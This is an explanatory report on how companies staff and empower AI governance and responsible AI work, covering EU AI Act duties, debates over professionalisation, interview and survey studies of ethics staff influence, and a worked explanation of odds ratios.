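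EU lawmakers weakened the AI literacy duty in 2026. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to make it voluntary, while the European Parliament preferred a more prescriptive rule, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the compromise, companies must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

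Companies must also consider what their staff already know, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The booking company could probably give most employees a short course, but the support staff who take over from the assistant would need to practise dealing with its typical mistakes. The duty creates work for trainers but doesn't require the company to create a permanent post.

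The second duty applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, overrule its output and stop it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for hiring tools and to August 2028 for AI in many products that already have their own EU safety laws.

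The authority required by Article 26 covers the use of a system, not its release. A recruiter at one of Workday's customers must be able to reject the software's rating of an applicant, but the article doesn't give an engineer at Workday the authority to hold back a new version. The recruiter also needs enough time to review the ratings. Someone with 400 applications to check in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably accept most of the ratings.

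The AI Act does not require companies to appoint an AI officer, and no major law seems to require a private company to have one with the protection that European data protection officers have. White House policy requires American federal agencies to have chief AI officers but gives them no special protection from dismissal. The AI Act does extend the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. An AI governance lead who reports an unlawful product to a regulator therefore has some protection from retaliation, but this protection does not cover repeated arguments about launch dates.

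### A profession, a speciality or everyone's job

People in the field disagree about whether AI governance should become a profession of its own. techUK, which makes the case for one, says organisations don't agree on where AI governance staff belong or what authority they should have, and that the job title risks becoming a label for anyone who deals with a problem involving AI. Some staff burn out as a result. A recognised profession could define the work, offer a career path and give colleagues a reason to take practitioners' advice seriously. techUK compares the field to privacy twenty years ago, when people also came to it from many backgrounds.

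It also lists the objections. Expensive qualifications would keep out people with less money, and rigid ones would exclude the philosophers and social scientists who helped start the field. A syllabus can quickly fall behind the technology. Practitioners might also treat ethical questions as a checklist, because a checklist is easier to teach and test.

Anyone may work in AI governance without a certificate, so a certificate can only help an applicant stand out from others. In law or medicine, as techUK points out, strict entry rules limit the number of practitioners, whose higher fees then pay for their long training. This argument for professional qualifications doesn't yet apply to AI governance, because certificates don't limit entry.

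The second view is that AI governance is a speciality within privacy, security or law. Many companies already do something close to this. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report* (2024), 69 per cent of chief privacy officers had taken on responsibility for AI governance. techUK mentions a proposal to add AI governance to the UK Cyber Security Council's career framework, and another to treat it as a branch of computing. Privacy, security and legal departments already have managers, budgets and a place in the release process.

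Existing departments may not have the staff, though, since privacy teams seem to be shrinking. Their expertise also covers only some of the harm. A privacy or security specialist would care about the salary leak but wouldn't necessarily test whether the summary assistant leaves out deadlines. The booking assistant could tell a patient to eat before an operation that requires fasting without breaking any privacy rule or being attacked.

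Some of the practitioners Rismani and Moon interviewed expected that everyone in a company would eventually be responsible for the ethical and social effects of AI. Many others thought companies would still need dedicated staff. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS tries to combine the two. Its Data & Trust Office sets policies, trained "data stewards" in each part of the business help colleagues with impact assessments, and any employee can join a team that attacks AI tools before release and suggests fixes.

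Engineers who feel responsible will catch faults that no reviewer would see, especially in small changes that skip formal review. But few will spend a week testing for a harm that isn't among their targets. Making everyone responsible works better alongside specialist staff than in place of them. techUK also says a company shouldn't treat its responsible AI specialist as the one person to blame when something goes wrong.

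On present evidence, the second view best describes most companies, at least for the governance lead's work. Keeping registers, following laws and running reviews are close to what privacy and compliance staff already do. Responsible AI engineers have a better claim to being a separate occupation in Abbott's sense, because designing tests for a system that gives different answers to the same question takes knowledge that most lawyers and many security specialists lack. The field may therefore split, with reviews going to compliance departments and testing to engineering. Companies would then still need someone to turn policies into requirements.

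For a company of 300 people that can afford only one specialist, the specialist's profession matters less than the job description. The description should name the person the specialist reports to, the releases the specialist must review, and who decides when the specialist and the product manager disagree. An applicant who can't find out at the interview who decides such disagreements should assume the job is advisory.

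## What studies find about influence on products

A job description can specify who decides when a specialist and a product manager disagree, but researchers have mostly relied on interviews to learn how such disagreements usually end. In these studies, AI ethics staff are fairly good at finding faults in a product but have much more trouble getting anyone to fix them.

### Measuring a fault and getting it fixed

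Ahlawat and colleagues held 26 interviews between February and July 2023 with people from eight companies. Three of the companies had 300 to 3,000 employees, and the other five had at least 80,000. The interviewees could explain at length how they had identified a problem, built a measure for it and worked with a product team, but many admitted they didn't really know what the team had then decided.

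One ethics team got a fairness measure added to the system its company used to compare new versions of a product, so engineers could see fairness next to the business figures. An interviewee from the team said that getting the measure included was one thing, but "having people take action on it is another".

Measuring a problem takes the product team little effort and changes nothing customers see, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a selling point. An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before release recalled the company's message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company already had formal release procedures and written AI ethics guidelines.

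The same scientist's team wanted to stop a generative AI product from handling certain kinds of sensitive material, because people could misuse that ability. The product team kept it because they thought it would help sell the product, but they accepted stricter limits elsewhere. The scientist also expected product teams to choose a quick patch nine times out of ten when responsible AI staff were not involved. A patch can stop the embarrassing output without fixing its cause. Similarly, the developers whom Poller and colleagues followed repaired the flaws on a list without changing their routines. Several of the study's most striking examples come from this one scientist, so they are weaker evidence of what usually happens than of what can happen.

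Some people who lacked power did not want more of it. Several interviewees saw their job as giving product teams good information, and even the frustrated scientist thought product managers should make the final decision, because they also have to consider whether a model is useful and affordable. This division of labour is reasonable if the product manager has some reason to care about the information.

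Part of the gap is technical. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues spent early 2025 interviewing 19 people, most of whom were building products on other firms' models. Some had plenty of test results but could not tell whether a failure came from the model's instructions, the search that fetches documents for it, or the model itself. The researchers call this the "results-actionability gap".

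The invented company's engineer faced this problem with the summary assistant, which left a deadline out of one in twelve summaries of large projects. The engineer could check 40 failed summaries to see whether the search had passed the right file to the model. If the search had failed to do so in 30 of them, the team should start there, because rewording the instructions can't help a model summarize a file it never received.

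A data scientist in the study avoided the gap by choosing measures "that I can actively do something to improve". This saves time, but a company that uses only such measures will stop measuring any harm it doesn't yet know how to fix. Another data scientist tied every test to a written requirement, so that when a test failed, the team could see which requirement the product had broken. The team would still have to find the cause, but nobody could dispute that the result mattered.

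### Three arguments that persuade product teams

Regulation was the most effective of three arguments that tended to work for the ethics staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' study. One interviewee said a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics staff therefore often asked the legal department which risks to work on first.

The second argument was that a safer product is a better product. Businesses will not buy an assistant that invents facts, so a product manager can justify time spent reducing these errors. Some staff made this argument to avoid a debate about values, while others sincerely believed that ethics and quality were much the same thing.

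Ethics staff also had more influence during crises, such as an election or bad publicity, when companies let them make changes that would normally have taken months to negotiate. This influence was temporary, but some of the changes lasted. During one such period, an engineer built a tool to distinguish types of sensitive content, which led to a broader project.

These arguments do not cover harm that is legal, affects few customers and attracts no publicity. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today" if there was no legal risk in the near future and a fix would seriously hurt the product's results. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team resisted because such content was too small a share of posts to affect its main targets. Other staff worked on explaining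 AI decisions to users until their teams moved to legal compliance.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. The term describes ethics work that covers what the law requires and what improves the product, but can do little about other moral questions. At the invented company, the salary leak would raise legal problems and the missing deadlines would annoy customers. The trust and safety specialist would have the hardest case to make, because the scammer who uses a free trial to write convincing demands for payment mostly harms people who have never heard of the company.

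The same arguments can also lead to bad decisions. If a company only wants to avoid embarrassment, the easiest way to fix an insulting answer about a minority may be to block every mention of that minority.

It is hard to say how much this minimum leaves out, because nobody in these studies counted the problems that staff found, sorted them by type and worked out what share went unfixed. Plenty of serious harm is illegal or bad for business, so a company that dealt with all of it would have done a great deal.

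### The personal risk of objecting

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to people who push for AI ethics within companies. It draws on 25 interviews. Of these, 21 were mainly with current or former AI ethics staff, and four were with people who worked on machine learning in other roles. The technology and consulting firms in the study had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees.

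Most product teams were friendly towards ethics staff, but few senior managers would delay a launch for them. Ali and colleagues call the staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because their jobs did not give them influence, so they had to gain it by persuasion. One learned each product team's jargon and rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics". Another found out who had the most influence on a team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation.

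Reorganisations kept destroying these relationships. An intern who had three bosses in three months could not find out what earlier staff had tried. He had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more money than restraining it, but he never saw any that was strong enough.

An employee whose objections slowed a launch could damage their own career and a colleague's, because companies promoted people for meeting launch dates and improving business figures. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to eventually find a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He said staff in his position had to tell the team when a product should be cancelled but were often too junior to make that decision themselves.

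Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and people from minorities, who often felt a stronger duty to speak up. One woman of colour said some reactions she received at work reminded her of racist and misogynist threads on Reddit, and she felt she had to answer them diplomatically.

The study by Ali and colleagues cannot show how often companies punish people who object, because many of the more than 150 people they contacted declined to be interviewed, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their employer's lawyers. Those who declined might have had worse experiences than those who took part, or people with a grievance might have been more willing to talk. But fear can affect products even if retaliation is rare. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff sometimes reduced their requests in advance because they expected product teams to refuse, and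 review records would not show what they left out.

### Guardrails or gatekeepers

Ethics staff in both studies saw product managers as the decision-makers. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States about their role, four fifths of them in the technology industry. Most described themselves as closer to guardrails, who uphold standards that senior managers have set, than to gatekeepers, who use independent judgment to decide whether a product with ethical problems goes ahead.

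One product manager assumed colleagues must already have approved an AI tool as responsible, because so many teams and so much bureaucracy were involved before a launch. Another said promotions depended on shipping products, so it would be a disaster for the company to stop people from shipping without telling them how to proceed. Possibly nobody is making these decisions if engineers think product managers make them and product managers think their bosses do.

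Both descriptions can be accurate. A product manager does not set the company's revenue target or decide how many engineers to hire. But the product manager at the invented company rejected a warning about incomplete summaries because it looked ugly, without having to involve anyone more senior. Many fixes are this small, and the product manager is the gatekeeper for them, whether or not it feels that way. The salary leak, found nine days before a conference, would more likely go to an executive.

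People also have an incentive to tell researchers that responsibility lies with their superiors. Smith and colleagues relied on product managers' own accounts and did not observe their work. They recruited partly through a large Californian technology company, which sent the invitation to its employees and partners. Google funded the research.

### What the survey of 303 people found

Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people who had listed product management as their field on a website that pays research participants. Only 49 per cent said they were actually product managers or leads. Another 24 per cent worked in product marketing, and the rest were mostly designers and engineers. Just a fifth worked in information technology.

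Of the respondents, 76.6 per cent said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like made it harder to use generative AI responsibly. Far fewer, 17.2 per cent, chose the option closest to confusion about who is responsible, which was a lack of clarity about expectations or about the relevance to their own role. Yet 27.4 per cent also said they faced no challenges. Added to the 76.6 per cent, that makes 104 per cent, so some people must have ticked both boxes or the published table contains a mistake.

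The most common precaution was considering privacy and protecting data, which 46.9 per cent of respondents said they did. Thirty per cent tested for bias, 25.4 per cent audited their AI tools, and 14.2 per cent did adversarial testing (red teaming). About a fifth took none of the listed actions.

These percentages do not measure how many AI products companies test before release, because the question was about what people do "when using gen AI tools". Respondents included people who used a chatbot to write emails or summarise meetings, and who had little reason to test it for weaknesses first.

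### What an odds ratio of 14.44 means

Smith and colleagues then examined which workplaces had more of these practices. They used logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a respondent did adversarial testing, to several conditions at once. The conditions were whether the organisation had leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI, a set of principles, a policy on generative AI, and clear incentives. They also controlled for the firm's size and industry.

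The results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 per cent chance gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds when a condition is present by the odds when it is absent, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

The largest ratio in the study was 14.44, for the link between having a generative AI policy and doing adversarial testing. The paper's summary describes such results as making some practices "up to fourteen times more likely", but that is not what an odds ratio measures. Suppose that 5 per cent of people at organisations without a policy do adversarial testing. The calculation for those with a policy is:

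Odds without a policy: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

Odds with a policy: 0.053 × 14.44 ≈ 0.76

Chance with a policy: 0.76 ÷ (1 + 0.76) ≈ 43%

An increase from 5 to 43 per cent is large, but it is less than ninefold. The more common a practice already is, the more the odds ratio differs from what people ordinarily mean by "times more likely".

| Assumed share who test without a policy | Share who test with a policy | Times as likely |
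|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 13 |
| 5% | 43% | 8.6 |
| 20% | 78% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 94% | 1.9 |

The figure of 14.44 is probably also imprecise, because only about 43 of the 303 respondents did any adversarial testing. If half of all respondents had a policy at work, a ratio near 14 would mean, ignoring the other conditions, that about 4 of the 43 testers had no policy. With 6 such testers, the ratio would be about 8, and with 2, about 27. The link between policies and testing may well be real, but its exact size is uncertain.

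The regression also does not show that writing a policy causes testing. A company that takes AI risk seriously may do both, and an employee who has tested a product by attacking it is more likely to have read the policy. The odds ratios for leaders' commitment were smaller, from 1.94 to 4.42, and do not show causation either.

Incentives had a statistically significant link with audits, bias tests and adversarial testing, which need money, specialists and other people's time, but not with protecting data or documenting models and data for others, which people can do on their own. This matches the interviews. A conscientious product manager can read a supplier's terms or keep customers' data out of a chatbot without asking anyone, but will struggle to pay for a red team.

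### A review of 161 studies

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). It reviews 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, that gathered evidence from people working on AI in industry.

Studies find that AI safety and governance work has become more professional. In studies from before 2023, it often depended on a few enthusiasts, some of whom learned about possible bias by chance or in casual conversations at work. Later studies describe dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests and standard documents. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

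Some of this apparent change may come from comparing different people at different companies. Vaast's study, which is included in the review, avoids this problem because it uses interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. These practitioners also thought that people had begun to treat AI ethics as more important, though this is evidence about attitudes rather than products.

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI staff lacked colleagues, money and time, and some feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. A company can professionalize this work and still support it poorly. For example, it could create a job title and write a procedure, then assign only two people to review sixty products.

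The figure of 120 is the number of papers, not companies. Many researchers recruit from the same large American firms, and about 80 per cent of the studies included participants from the United States. The review also includes Ali and colleagues' paper, so the two are not independent evidence.

Fairness measurements are less reliable than the interviews with ethics staff might suggest. Deng and colleagues describe people who removed sex from a model's data and assumed this would remove the bias, although other data can reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some and used them to call the model fair. A product manager may therefore be right to ignore such results, even if the manager's reasons are poor.

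Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they reviewed. Microsoft benefits if readers believe companies are getting better at this work. But the review is unflattering to industry, and its authors warn that new roles and committees can become "symbolic compliance", which satisfies a regulator without changing the product. A more serious limit is that most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applicants. Researchers have studied generative AI products much less.

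### Start-ups and small firms

Deng and colleagues conclude that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to support responsible AI work. They cite a study by Crockett and colleagues in which people at small firms understood why they should check their models for bias but had little capacity to do so while the business was struggling to survive.

Much of the evidence on influence is of little use for understanding such firms. The smallest company in Ali and colleagues' sample had about 6,000 employees. Ahlawat and colleagues included eight people from companies with 300 to 3,000 staff, but did not report their experiences separately. The invented company of 300 people would be at the bottom of that range.

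Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, six of whom worked in organisations with 50 people or fewer. One, a designer of a creative writing assistant in an organisation of fewer than five, ran the same request for many characters and used a huge spreadsheet to mark each reply out of ten for how much it sounded like the character. At an educational company with no more than 50 staff, the most important check was a designer's own impression of the output. The researchers defend these "vibe checks" as a sensible response to unpredictable software. The checks are a good way to notice that a story is dull, but a poor way to find a fault that appears once in 500 uses or affects only customers unlike the designer.

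Start-ups measure much less than larger firms, but they may find it easier to fix the problems they find. The designer with the spreadsheet could change the instructions the same afternoon, without having to persuade a product team. The product managers who assumed that someone else had dealt with ethics usually worked at larger organisations, where another department might have done so. Staff at a five-person firm know that they have no such department.

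Culture may matter too. Smith and colleagues cite research by Sloane and Zakrzewski (2022), which found that ethical practices succeeded at German AI start-ups when staff treated them as a shared responsibility. Those firms could draw on a German tradition of making company decisions in groups, so a start-up in California might not get the same result by copying their practices.

### The charge of ethics washing

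*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as ethics that serves as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The company publishes values and principles, but release dates and partnerships determine what it does.

These studies find that ethics staff do influence products, contrary to the charge that they are only there for show. At the companies with the most established programmes in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, a responsible AI review was a normal part of a release, alongside the reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Reviewers could require essential changes before launch and let less essential ones wait. Senior managers read the review documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked favourable data. Product teams knew the review was coming, so they had to think about harm earlier.

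Only a small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that projects began with a mandatory assessment and that a committee had to approve sensitive uses. They mostly liked this process. They were interviewed before much of the formalisation that Deng and colleagues found in later studies.

A company can also review its products routinely without the reviews ever making it give up something it wants. The scientist who had three months before a launch worked at a company with formal procedures, but the product team still kept the feature it wanted to sell. Waldman reached a similar conclusion about privacy assessments.

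A company's motives are a poor guide to whether its ethics work changes products. Ali and colleagues consider ethics washing too simple an explanation, because determined employees do get some changes made, though inconsistently. Several of Smith and colleagues' interviewees said that principles backed by senior managers made it easier to raise a concern, so even principles published for publicity may later help employees raise concerns about a launch.

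The evidence best supports the claim that companies let ethics staff change products mainly where the law, customers or the press already push for the same change. This is a narrower criticism than the charge of ethics washing usually implies. The staff still do important work, because somebody has to notice the problem and explain which law or customer it concerns. But people whom neither regulators nor customers are thinking about get little protection.

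### Harm that did not happen

Interviewees can report whether anyone consulted them, who made a decision and what changed in the product, but they cannot know how much harm the change prevented, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that this uncertainty made it hard for ethics teams to defend their budgets.

Suppose a company adds a warning to its assistant, and complaints about wrong answers fall from 40 a month to 25. The warning may have caused the drop, but the supplier may also have improved its model that month, or customers may have stopped bothering to complain. To test whether the warning made a difference, the company could show it to a random half of its customers, as Twitter did with its prompt about insulting replies.

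Experiments on the specialists themselves are harder to run, and few researchers have tried anything like them. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among their 161 studies, compared with 106 studies that used interviews. Their review did not cover experiments that companies run on their customers, such as Twitter's. A large software company could test the specialists' influence by randomly assigning a responsible AI engineer to 30 of 60 planned features at the design stage, while the other 30 wait for the usual review before launch. Outside testers who did not know which features had been assigned an engineer could then look for faults in all 60.

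Even this experiment would probably miss rare, severe faults. If one feature in 200 has a fault as bad as the salary leak, there is about a three in four chance that none of the 60 features would have one. The experiment would also count faults rather than injuries or losses, and some faults never hurt anyone.

Interviews can also miss changes that engineers make because they expect a specialist to object, since the specialist may never hear about them. And a specialist may take credit for a change that the engineers had already planned.

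Ahlawat and colleagues suggest an easier check. Any company with an agreed limit on a measure such as bias could record how often product updates exceed it and how often managers approve those updates anyway. If 40 updates exceeded the limit in a year and managers approved 34 of them, managers would not be treating the limit as binding, or perhaps it was too low. Reading their reasons for the approvals would help to show which.
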